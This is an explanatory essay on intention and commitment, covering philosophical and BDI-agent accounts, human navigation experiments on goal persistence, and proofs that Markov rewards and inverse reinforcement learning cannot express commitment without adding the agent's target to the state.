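Buridan's ass is a hungry donkey that stands halfway between two equal piles of hay. If it moves only when it wants one pile more than the other, it will starve. On Bratman's account, a person in this position can settle on one pile without coming to want it more.

However, an observer doesn't need intentions to explain why the donkey eats. A Boltzmann-rational walker who likes both cafés equally is equally likely to leave cell 5 in either direction. After a step left, A is four steps away and B is six, so distance alone gives the walker a reason to continue toward A. On a calm street, a random first step followed by a desire for the nearer café therefore produces much the same walk as an intention. The two explanations predict clearly different walks only when a gust makes B the nearer café.

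The story of Ulysses tests a different part of the account. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When he hears the song, he begs them to untie him.

Ulysses intended to sail past the Sirens, but he predicted that he would abandon this intention. Planning to sail past unbound would have conflicted with his beliefs, so he made the rope part of the plan. The rope took away an option, so it worked just as well after he changed his mind. An observer who sees only the ship's course can't tell whether he kept his intention.

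Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, discusses whether intending to do something can give you a reason to do it, even without anything like Ulysses's rope to hold you to the plan. He uses a simple case from Howard Sobel, in which someone offers you a nickel if you can form the intention to hand over a pencil later. You get the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Before you form the intention, you have no reason to give up the pencil, and the slight bother is a reason not to. Mintoff argues that a rational person could form the intention, and that handing over the pencil must then have become rational, because rational people don't intend to do irrational things.

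A sceptic can reverse the argument: if you are rational and can foresee that handing over the pencil will gain you nothing, you can't form the intention to hand it over. If Mintoff is right, the walker in cell 6 may have a reason to continue to A simply because they chose it earlier.

### A goal kept until reached or out of reach

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which someone can drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. In the version that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out, a person has a persistent goal that *p* if the person

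1. chooses that *p* will be true later,
2. believes that *p* is not true now, and
3. will not drop this choice before believing either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

For the walker, *p* is "I am in café A". All three conditions still hold after the gust, so the walker still has the goal in cell 6. The definition doesn't include how much the walker likes B.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. This excludes accidents like Tom's, because Tom did not believe he was about to kill his uncle when he ran him over.

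Creel and colleagues discuss several objections by Munindar Singh. One is that, on this definition, nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A walker who has just intentionally stepped left has already done what a second intention to step left would aim at, so condition 2 fails. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome, so the walker steps left once to reach cell 4 and again to reach cell 3.

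Another objection is that the definition is too rigid. Meyer and colleagues describe someone who gives up a trip to Paris after being invited to speak at an important conference. The trip is still possible, so condition 3 would require the traveller to keep the goal even though they have found something better to do.

Cohen and Levesque replied by adding a weaker, *relativised* kind of commitment, which a person may also drop when some further condition no longer holds. For example, someone walking to A because a friend is waiting there may stop if the friend leaves.

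The reply works, but whether the walker keeps the goal then depends on the condition. If the condition is "A is the better choice from here", a walker who likes both cafés equally will drop the goal after the gust, just as someone without any commitment would. If it is "A is serving coffee", the walker will keep the goal. The definition allows either condition, so it doesn't predict how persistent anyone will be.

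### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Whereas Cohen and Levesque built intention out of belief and choice, Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat it as a basic attitude alongside beliefs and goals. They represent the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Roughly, goals correspond to some of the branches that the agent believes possible, and intentions to some of those. Unlike desires, which may conflict, goals and intentions must be consistent.

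This also deals with side effects. Someone who believes a filling always hurts can intend to have the filling without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff point out that Cohen and Levesque's theory guarantees this result only if the person will at some point stop believing that the pain must follow.

If intention is treated as a separate attitude, different agents can have different rules for dropping it. Rao and Georgeff define three such rules, which the table applies to a walker who intends to reach A and learns either that A has closed for good or that B now offers something much better.

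| Commitment | The walker keeps the intention until they | A closes | B improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | believe they have reached A | Keeps trying to reach A | Continues to A |
| Single-minded | believe they have reached A, or no longer believe they can | Gives up A and may go to B | Continues to A |
| Open-minded | believe they have reached A, or no longer have it as a goal | Gives up A and may go to B | Goes to B if the offer changes their goal |

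A blindly committed walker cannot accept that A has closed for good, because Rao and Georgeff's other axioms imply that people believe they can achieve what they intend.

Open-minded commitment is closest to how people behave, but it only partly fills in the last cell of the table, because it links the intention to the goal without specifying how much better B has to be before the goal changes. Rao and Georgeff left deliberation and reconsideration for later work.

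### Commitment to a goal, a plan or a time

Someone can be stubborn about where to go and flexible about how to get there, or the other way round. Suppose the street has a tram. A walker who has settled on A but will walk or take the tram, whichever is quicker, is committed only to the goal. Another walker, who has decided to go on foot and stays on the pavement when the tram pulls up, is committed to a particular plan.

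Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. On the street, such an agent might switch to B if it came to prefer B, but refuse to reconsider walking while it was still heading for A. An observer therefore has to specify what the agent stays committed to. In the original example, the agent stays committed only to the goal of reaching A after the gust.

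None of this determines when an agent will act. Rao and Georgeff's logic requires agents to give up each intention eventually, but that may take years. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with Bobby, a household robot. The first version of Bobby abandons each task as soon as someone gives it another. An update stops this, but Bobby now leaves everything to the last minute. When its owner asks for dinner at seven, Bobby stays committed to making it but sets out for the shop just before closing time, is delayed by an open bridge and arrives too late.

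Van Zee and colleagues represent an intention as an action paired with a time, such as buying food at two o'clock. Bobby's intentions are coherent if it believes it could carry them all out at their planned times. Bobby can be unsure whether an action's preconditions will hold, but it must not believe that they won't. It can therefore plan to cook for friends who haven't confirmed, but should drop the plan if they cancel.

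This condition can have odd results. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, and can't afford both. If robbing a bank in between is the only way to do both, the two intentions are still coherent, and together they imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

### Are intentions anything more than desires and beliefs?

Bratman and his followers hold that intentions are a distinct state with their own norms. For example, a person can rationally want to be in two cafés at noon but cannot rationally intend to be in both. Reductionists reply that an intention consists of ordinary desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman names Audi, Beardsley and Churchland as defenders of this view. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) defends it against the charge that it fails to explain basic facts about intention.

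A reductionist could explain the walk by saying that choosing A gave the walker a desire to finish what they had started. If this desire is worth more than two steps, the walker will continue to A from cell 6. The reductionist could explain the norm by saying that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, so someone who intended to be in both cafés at noon would have contradictory beliefs.

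How much this matters to an observer depends on how long the extra desire lasts. If choosing A makes the walker like it more from then on, they should lean towards A the next morning too, whereas an intention would have ended on arrival. But if the desire appears in cell 5 and vanishes in café A, it leads to the same behaviour as an intention would. The observer then has to model a state that lasts from the choice to the arrival, whether it is called a desire or an intention.

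Other critics accept intentions but think philosophers overstate their importance. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, with the main role going to actions. Commitment may be only a way to reduce how much people have to think. Part of Bratman's case for plans rests on people's limited time, so the disagreement is over whether there would still be a reason for commitment if thinking took no time or effort.

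Suppose one gust in ten leaves the walker at a point where switching cafés would save two steps. Checking after every gust saves an average of 0.2 steps per check. If a check takes as much effort as half a step, the walker does better never to check, although this will sometimes mean walking two extra steps.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman defends a limited version of this reasoning. He argues that keeping to a plan without thinking about it can be rational because it comes from a good habit of when to reconsider. He restricts the argument to these unthinking cases to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. A walker who has already noticed that B is nearer has done the thinking, so the habit no longer justifies walking on to A. If people persist even then, saving thought can't be the whole explanation.

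### How often to reconsider

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off by simulating agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, if thinking took little time. Bold agents also improved if they reconsidered when their target disappeared.

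A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that every new target is a hole five steps away, that each step takes one unit of time, and that a hole is equally likely to vanish at any moment. The bold agent thinks once and then walks all the way, even if the hole has gone. The cautious agent thinks before every step and picks another hole if the first has vanished. If holes last *L* units on average and thinking takes *c* units, the bold agent's score per unit of time is

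exp(−(5 + *c*)/*L*) / (5 + *c*).

With *s* = exp(−(1 + *c*)/*L*) for the chance that a hole survives one round of thinking and stepping, the cautious agent's score is

*s*⁵ / ((1 + *c*)(1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + *s*⁴)).

The table shows the number of holes each agent reaches per 100 units of time.

| Time to think | Average life of a hole | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
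| 0.1 | 5 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The cautious agent does better in the fast-changing world when thinking takes little time, but the bold agent does better in both worlds when thinking takes as long as a step. No single degree of commitment is best everywhere, so an observer can't infer how persistent someone will be just by assuming they are rational.

### What a model of commitment must reproduce

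According to Creel (2005), in a thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing artificial agents, and not as a logic for reasoning about other agents' minds. An observer has to turn such a theory into predictions about behaviour. Cohen and Levesque took seven requirements for a theory of intention from Bratman, which the 1994 overview *Cohen and Levesque* lists. Together with the points about partial plans and reconsideration, they suggest that a model should reproduce the following behaviours:

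- People who like two options equally settle on one of them.
- They keep pursuing it after a setback, even if the other option is now slightly better, and may choose differently another day.
- If one method fails, they try again or find another.
- They start with incomplete plans, fill in the details later, and pass over options that conflict with what they have already settled.
- They stop when they believe that they have succeeded or can't succeed, or when their reason for the plan has gone.
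- They sometimes reconsider for other reasons, such as a much better offer.
- They don't pursue the side effects of their plans, even when they expect them.

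## Evidence that people stick to a chosen goal

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used the navigation game behind the street example to test whether people stick to a goal they have chosen. Players used the arrow keys to move a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, and earned a bonus for arriving quickly and in few steps. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment, so players who kept heading for a restaurant after it had become the farther one were working against their own bonus.

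Cheng and colleagues compared the players with a simulated Boltzmann-rational agent. The agent's MDP included only the figure's position and gave both restaurants the same reward. *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, an earlier paper on the same game by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, lists the settings: a reward of 30 for reaching either restaurant, a penalty of 1/30 per step, γ = 0.9 and β = 2.5. An agent with these settings makes very few mistakes. If one restaurant is seven steps away and the other nine, it will step towards the farther one less than once in 100 tries.

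### Staying on course after a drift

In Experiment 1, 50 students played ten rounds each. They knew that each step had a 10 per cent chance of a drift, which would push the figure into a neighbouring cell. In the last round, the experimenters deliberately triggered a drift as soon as a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. It pushed the figure one cell the opposite way, leaving the player's original choice two steps farther than the alternative, as the gust does on the street. No player reported noticing anything unusual.

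Of the 50 players, 35 (70 per cent) still went to the original restaurant, while none of 50 simulated agents did. Random drifts in earlier rounds had created the same situation 14 times, and players kept to the original restaurant in 12 of those cases. When a random drift left the two restaurants equally far away, players chose the original in 30 of 41 cases, while the agent chose each restaurant half the time.

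A strong preference for one restaurant is an unlikely explanation in this game, because the restaurants were interchangeable and their positions changed every round. Random error is also a poor explanation. On the street, a walker with equal preferences and β = 1 would make far more mistakes than the simulated agent, but would still end up at café A only about 7 per cent of the time after the gust. Players were not protecting earlier progress either, because none of their steps before the planted drift had favoured either restaurant, and the drift cancelled the first step that would have done so.

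The main weakness is that each player faced the planted drift only once. With 50 players, a result of 70 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 56 to 81 per cent. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication in which 56 per cent of 50 new players kept to the original restaurant. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, and together they give 63 per cent.

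The replication alone does not rule out the possibility that players chose again at random after the drift, ignoring a difference of two steps. In that case, about half would have returned to the original restaurant. The cases in which a drift left both restaurants equally far away are better evidence against this explanation, because players choosing again at random would have picked each restaurant about equally often.

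### Choosing a path that closes off an option

Experiment 2a tested whether people, without being asked, bind themselves to a choice by ruling out the alternative. Barriers on the grid created a fork where one path led to only one restaurant, while the other still allowed the player to reach either. Both paths were equally short routes to the restaurant they shared. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer either path, but a player who has settled on that restaurant may prefer the path that leads only there.

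Twenty students played 288 rounds each, reaching the fork after 0, 1, 2, 4 or 6 steps. In the preregistered Experiment 2b, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test online with 61 people. For 30 of these people, the researchers kept the barriers the same but moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths led to both restaurants. The table shows how often players took the path that led to a single restaurant. The last row shows how often they took that same path after the restaurants were moved.

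| Steps before the fork | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2a | 43% | 44% | 65% | 86% | 80% |
| Experiment 2b | 34% | – | – | 64% | – |
| Experiment 2b, both paths open | 45% | – | – | 48% | – |

The last row shows that players were not just reacting to the shape of the barriers. The preference for the restricted path was weaker in the second experiment but still clear. It also took a few steps to appear, which fits the idea that settling on a goal takes time.

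At the start, players in Experiment 2b preferred the path that kept both restaurants within reach to the restricted path, which led to only one. Cheng and colleagues call this "commitment avoidance" and suggest that undecided people deliberately postpone the choice. There may be a simpler explanation. If every player picks a restaurant at random before moving, half will pick the one that only the open path reaches. If the other half choose between the paths at random, 25 per cent of all players will take the restricted path. The observed 34 per cent lies between this figure and the 50 per cent expected from the simulated agent, so some players may have committed early.

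Experiment 2a ended with another planted drift, which pushed players back to a cell equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of the 20 players returned to their original choice, compared with 11 of 20 simulated agents. Persisting took no more steps than switching, so the result shows that players remembered their choice but does not show what they would sacrifice for it.

### Planning for the next target

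Experiment 3 examined the partial plans that Bratman describes, in which people decide on a distant goal before they have decided on the nearer steps. Twenty students played a game like Pac-Man, with two targets always on the screen. When a player reached one, it disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere. A player who had already decided to go to the remaining target next would be reluctant to switch to the new one.

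Players favoured the older target. When both targets were equally far away, players started towards the older one after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new one. When one target was five steps farther away than the other, players chose the farther one in 17 per cent of rounds if it was the older target, but in only 4 per cent if it was new. The simulated agent showed no such bias.

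This commitment was weak. According to the curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the choices, being the older target affected players' choices about as much as being 0.8 steps closer. The older target had also been on the screen longer, so players had more time to work out a route to it and may have favoured it for that reason, without having settled on it.

The fitted curve also shows that people judge distances less precisely than the simulated agent does. Without the bias towards older targets, players would still have chosen a target two steps farther away about a quarter of the time. If players were equally imprecise in Experiment 1, it would be fairer to compare the 70 per cent who persisted with a baseline of about 25 per cent rather than zero. The difference is still large, although the two games are not the same.

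### Four rival explanations

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a mental state distinct from desire. But their comparison agent lacks much more than intentions. It has no memory of which restaurant it was heading for, no penalty for thinking or changing its goal, and no incentive to make its behaviour look a certain way. The experiments therefore show that position and equal rewards for the restaurants aren't enough to explain what people do, but they leave open several explanations other than a distinct state of intention.

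| Result | Saving mental effort | Cost of switching | Random choice at the start | Being readable to an imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to a restaurant that is now farther away | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taking the restricted path after several steps | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Taking the open path at the start | No | No | Possibly | Not in the existing model |
| Favouring the older target | Yes | If the cost is mental | Only if players choose an order for both targets | In principle |

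**Saving mental effort.** Following a settled plan takes less thought than comparing the restaurants again. If this is why players persist, more of them should switch when they have time to think. In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng and colleagues paused the game for two or five seconds after each drift. The share of players who kept to their original restaurant fell from 70 per cent without a pause to 30 per cent with either pause. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and data collection was still under way.

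This is the best evidence that much of the persistence comes from not stopping to think. It also fits Bratman's defence of persistence, which covers only people who haven't reconsidered. However, a pause not only gives players time to plan but also interrupts a rapid series of key presses and lets them notice where the figure has landed. The longer pause had no greater effect than the shorter one, so noticing may have mattered more than planning. The groups were too small, though, to reveal a modest difference between the two pauses.

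Saving mental effort explains players' choice at the fork less well. A path to a single restaurant leaves less to think about later, but recognising that path also takes thought. In *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, a paper on the same experiment, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) add that players who reached the fork later were more biased, even though they had more time to think.

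Players may stick to a goal because they dislike switching. If switching feels as bad as walking three extra steps, a player will accept a detour of two to avoid it. This explains the drift results without assuming that players are trying to save thought. It doesn't explain the fork, because a player who has chosen a restaurant can reach it by either path without switching. In the target game, the dislike would have to be of the mental act of switching, since the new target appears before the player has taken a step towards the old one.

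A player could pick a restaurant at random at the start and ignore the other one from then on. This explains the drift results, but it is hardly an alternative to commitment, because the player has settled on one restaurant. It also can't explain why players came to prefer the restricted path after several steps.

Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, propose another explanation: adopting a goal is rewarding in itself because it immediately tells people what to do. In their study, adults and children aged four to six chose between goals such as helping a hungry kitten and helping a lost one. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, participants tended to keep their first choice even when it later became harder to achieve than the alternative. The task required almost no planning, so it is harder to attribute their persistence to the effort of replanning. But a reward for having a goal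 doesn't explain the fork either, because the player has the same goal on both paths.

### Acting for an imagined observer

The fourth explanation is that people act so that others can tell what they are doing, and keep up the habit when alone. The 2022 paper turns this idea into a model, in which an agent applies inverse planning to its own behaviour:

1. The agent begins by pursuing both restaurants, without favouring either.
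2. After each step, it calculates how probable an observer would consider each goal.
3. Once these probabilities differ by more than a small threshold, it selects one goal at random, with the more probable goal having the better chance.
4. From then on, it ignores the reward at the other restaurant and receives a bonus for moves that make its goal clear.

If β = 1 and the priors are equal, a first step left on the street gives café A a probability of 0.88 and café B 0.12. The difference, 0.76, is far above the 0.08 threshold that Cheng and colleagues chose to fit their data, so the agent will commit at once, most likely to A.

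The bonus for moving to a new cell is proportional to

P(cell | chosen goal) / Σ P(cell | goal),

where the sum runs over both goals. At the fork, suppose the agent has chosen the restaurant that both paths reach. Someone with that goal would take either path half the time, while someone heading for the other restaurant would always take the open path. The ratio is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1 for the restricted path and 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, for the open one. The agent takes the restricted path because it makes the goal obvious.

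The model's choices at the fork had a correlation of 0.98 with players' choices, but this is less impressive because Cheng and colleagues adjusted two parameters to fit only five percentages. With the same parameters, the model returned to its original restaurant after the planted drift in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for people. But this persistence comes from ignoring the other restaurant's reward, so a model without an observer could produce it too. The model also predicts no preference at a fork right at the start, so it doesn't explain why players in Experiment 2b favoured the open path there.

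In a further test, 60 people watched recorded paths and guessed where they led. After eight steps, they gave the true destination an average probability of 0.73 for human players' paths, 0.75 for the model's and 0.66 for the reward-maximising agent's. The destination was easier to guess from the human paths than from the agent's, but this doesn't show that players were trying to make it easier, because a path that leads to only one restaurant reveals the destination whatever the reason for taking it.

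If people act for an imagined observer, a real one might strengthen the effect. The 2025 study tested this with three more groups of 50 players. When a stranger sat in the room reading a book, 86 per cent kept to their original restaurant after the planted drift, compared with 56 per cent of those who played alone. The figure was 92 per cent when another person was playing on the same grid, and 88 per cent when the other player was a program that players believed was a person.

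The size of this effect depends on the comparison group. In the earlier paper with the pauses, Cheng and colleagues compared 86 per cent for observed players with 70 per cent for those who played alone, a difference just short of statistical significance. But 86 per cent is clearly higher than the combined 63 per cent for the two groups who played alone. Distraction is an unlikely cause, because players with a stranger in the room took no more unnecessary steps in the other rounds than those who were alone.

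The evidence on timing supports the theory less well. If people act to be readable, they would be expected to reveal their destination sooner when someone is watching. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, reported that an observer made people commit sooner. But in the full paper a year later, Cheng and colleagues found that an observer made no difference to how quickly players' paths revealed their destination.

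Players who shared the grid revealed their destinations later. They also tended to avoid the other player's restaurant, although the instructions said that both could go to the same one. When the other player was the program, the two ended up at different restaurants in 70 per cent of rounds. Another person or program can therefore affect which goal people choose as well as how firmly they keep to it, so an observer watching people together can't assume that each one chooses independently.

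### Children and attention

In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave a shorter version of the target game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. The six-year-olds chose the older target 56.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the adults in Experiment 3. The five-year-olds chose it 44.2 per cent of the time. This suggests a slight preference for new targets, but the margin of error includes an even split.

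The children also took an attention test in which they had to press one key when a cat followed a dog and another key for every other pair of animals. Children who made better use of the first picture to prepare their response were more likely to favour older targets (a correlation of 0.40, or 0.32 after allowing for age). Zhai and colleagues argue that commitment depends on keeping attention on the chosen goal when something new appears. The correlation alone can't establish this, because the five-year-olds may have had a plan and been distracted by the new target, or may never have planned beyond the first target.

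Chu and Schulz found that children as young as four kept to a goal after explicitly choosing it, which makes the first possibility more plausible. In the target game, nobody asked the children to choose their next target in advance.

Brain research also links persistence to attention. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues scanned 30 people and tested 26 patients with brain lesions on a task where they repeatedly decided whether to continue with a goal or give up their progress for a better option. People who persisted more also paid more attention to their current goal in a separate task. Holton and colleagues argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, drives this commitment. Their participants had progress to lose, unlike the players facing the planted drift, so the two kinds of persistence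 may have different causes.

Overlapping teams centred on Zhejiang University and the University of California, Los Angeles ran all the grid experiments, including the replication, while other research groups ran the kitten and brain studies. Except in the online study, the adult players were young people from the university's participant pool. They chose between identical restaurants a few key presses away, and persisting after the planted drift took two extra steps. These experiments give little indication of how firmly people keep to a career or a medical treatment, where the options differ and they have months to reconsider.

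## Whether a reward function can express a commitment

Most players in Cheng and colleagues' game kept to their chosen restaurant after a drift, whereas a simulated agent that knew only its position and the rewards never did. This suggests that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot represent a commitment at all. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Standard IRL attaches rewards to states and actions that the observer can see.
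2. The policy that follows from these rewards depends only on the present state.
3. A committed agent can act differently in the same state, depending on what it settled earlier.

If all three are true, no reward function that standard IRL can return will reproduce a committed agent's behaviour.

### Two days on the street

Suppose that on Monday the walker steps left from cell 5, a gust blows them from cell 4 to cell 6, and they walk left to café A. On Tuesday the walker steps right from cell 5, a gust blows them from cell 6 to cell 4, and they walk right to café B.

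Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards at the cafés, with a cost of 1 per step and no discounting. In cell 6, A is six steps away and B is four. Going to A on Monday is optimal only if

r(A) − 6 ≥ r(B) − 4, so r(A) − r(B) ≥ 2.

The distances are reversed in cell 4, so Tuesday's walk requires r(B) − r(A) ≥ 2. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions.

Rewards elsewhere on the street don't help. Suppose that some reward function, with any numbers on any cells and steps, makes every step of both walks optimal. The walker went left from cells 4, 5 and 6 on Monday and right from all three on Tuesday, so in each of these cells both directions must be equally good. An agent then loses nothing by choosing either direction on any visit. It can go left whenever it is in cell 5 and right whenever it is in cell 4, and so pace between the two for ever. With γ below 1, pacing earns exactly as much as walking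 to a café. Without discounting, and with gusts too rare to matter, the two directions can tie only if

V(5) = R(5, left) + V(4) and V(4) = R(4, right) + V(5).

Adding these gives R(5, left) + R(4, right) = 0, which is impossible if every step has a cost.

The Boltzmann model allows both walks but makes them improbable. Together they contain eight choices in cells 4, 5 and 6, with as many steps left as right in each cell. A policy that depends only on the cell makes these choices most likely when it gives left and right equal probability in each of the three cells. The eight choices therefore have a probability of at most (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, whatever the rewards are. A walker who tosses a coin once each morning and keeps to the result would make the same choices with probability 1/4.

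### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A *Markov* reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They imagine a designer who wants a reward function that will lead a learning agent to do a task. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every policy in the set earns the highest possible value from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

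One of the paper's examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes these four policies better than all others. The Monday and Tuesday example is the same task in one dimension. In a smaller example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must choose a different action in each state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too.

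Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as all of them beat the rest. No reward function meets this requirement in the street example either. Suppose "always left" is the best policy and "always right" comes second. Since "always right" is not optimal, there must be a cell where a walker who otherwise goes right would gain by going left. Changing that one step gives a policy that beats "always right" and belongs to neither type.

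The wind matters to this argument because gusts take the walker to cells where the policies differ. On a calm street, a walker who always goes left from cell 5 never visits cells 6 to 10, so no reward function could make "always left" better than a policy that differs only in those cells. Abel and colleagues give a similar example with an unreachable state.

Such failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them. The share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. "Always left" and "always right" are very unlike each other, since they disagree in every cell.

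However, these limits apply to rewards that are "Markov with respect to the same state space", as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) puts it. A designer can avoid them by changing the states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example that ranks any policy choosing different actions in two states above any policy choosing the same action in both. Markov rewards can't express this ranking, but a *reward machine* can. A reward machine keeps track of the stage a task has reached, so it can reward the same action differently at different stages.

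### Adding the target to the state

On the street, the observer can do something similar by adding the walker's current target to the state. The target is A, B or "none", so the eleven cells become 33 states. The walker chooses a target in the morning, and it returns to "none" on arrival. Both cafés give the same reward, but changing target on the way subtracts *k* from the total.

In cell 6 with target A, continuing costs 6 and switching to B costs *k* + 4, so the walker should continue if *k* is greater than 2. Under the same condition, they continue to B from cell 4 on Tuesday. Pacing is no longer optimal, because the two directions tie only when the walker is choosing a target, and after that every step back wastes effort. The next morning the target is "none", so a walker who starts in cell 6 goes to B.

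The model must also require the walker to choose a target before the first step. Otherwise, a reward-maximising walker would never choose one, since having no target avoids any risk of incurring the switching penalty *k*. The penalty can explain why people keep a target, but not why they choose one in the first place. Bratman's points about limited time and coordination would have to explain that.

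An experimenter could measure *k* by using larger gusts. The table shows how often a walker heading for A would continue after a gust, assuming β = 1 and a single decision to continue or switch.

| Cell after the gust | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps to A compared with B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Continues to A if *k* = 0 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Continues to A if *k* = 5 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |

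The walker is equally likely to continue or switch when the extra distance equals *k*, and β determines how steeply the probability of continuing falls as that distance grows. Data from a single gust size can't determine both *k* and β. In Cheng and colleagues' two experiments, 63 per cent of the people who played alone persisted when A was two steps farther away, which implies that *k* is about 2.3 steps if β = 2 and about 3.1 if β = 0.5. These estimates also assume that everyone has the same *k*, although some people may be much more persistent than others.

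There is more than one way to build persistence into the state. The observer could add a bonus of 3 for reaching the café the walker chose first that day, instead of penalising a switch. After one gust, the bonus gives the same predictions as *k* = 3. But suppose a strong gust takes a walker who chose A to cell 8. B is now six steps nearer than A, so the walker turns towards B under either model. If another gust then takes them back to cell 5, a walker with a switching penalty continues to B, while a walker with a first-choice bonus returns to A.

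All this requires the observer to know the target, which isn't visible. The observer could use the direction of the day's first step instead. This works for Monday and Tuesday, but fails if the first step was a slip or if the walker decided later, as Cheng and colleagues' players often seemed to do.

The designer of an artificial agent can avoid the problem by storing the target explicitly. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an intention is a structure that lasts from one step to the next, with a target, a priority and separate conditions for persisting and for ending. It can be dormant but still in force. Anyone with access to such an agent's memory could look up its intentions instead of inferring them from its behavior.

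### Intentions in the policy

Ruiz-Serra and Harré would look for the walker's intention in the policy. They write that intentions "reflect an agent's commitment to acting", and that in an MDP they appear in how the agent selects actions to maximise expected utility. If the policy depends only on the cell, this account leaves out what distinguishes an intention from a desire. The rewards and transition probabilities then determine how good each action is, so the intention adds only a way to choose between equally good actions. The intention also can't persist or lapse, because the policy is the same before and after the gust.

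Ruiz-Serra and Harré's view is much more plausible if the policy may also depend on the target. "With target A, go left from cell 6" is then part of a policy, and it describes what the commitment does. Whether an intention can be part of a policy therefore depends on what the state includes. Ruiz-Serra and Harré say that methods that model intentions as well as desires and beliefs still need to be developed.

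Their review also describes *mixed policies*, which have some memory. An agent with a mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. A walker who chooses between "always left" and "always right" this way would produce Monday's and Tuesday's walks with probability 1/4. A mixed policy therefore relaxes the second premise without adding a target to the state.

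But such a walker never reconsiders, so a gust could leave them next door to B and they would still walk nine steps to A. Equal rewards at the cafés don't explain the behaviour either, because going to whichever café was nearer would do better than the mixed policy.

An IRL algorithm may also miss the pattern entirely. Many algorithms summarise demonstrations by how often each action or feature occurs. Over Monday and Tuesday together, the agent takes as many steps left as right in cells 4, 5 and 6, as a coin-tosser would on average. The commitment shows only in which steps occur on the same day, and averaging over days discards this information.

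### Translating between intentions and policies

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) gives rules for translating each into the other. In the paper, an intention is a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and an intention-plan, or *i-plan*, is a sequence of actions for reaching that state.

To extract an i-plan from a policy, Simari and Parsons follow the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until they reach a state whose value is a local maximum. That state is the intention. For the policy "always left" starting in cell 5, the i-plan is five steps left and the intention is to be in A. They also show that an agent's i-plans agree with an optimal policy if the agent always adopts the best intention, then the best plan for it, and breaks ties consistently.

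To turn an i-plan into a policy, they assign rewards that increase along the planned path and are zero everywhere else. On the street, cell 5 could have a reward of 1, cell 4 a reward of 2, and so on up to 6 in café A. A standard algorithm for solving MDPs then works out what to do in the remaining cells. If the walker can stay in A and keep collecting the reward, the best policy is to go left from every cell. (If the rewards stopped on arrival and γ were 0.9, the walker would do better to pace back and forth just outside the café.)

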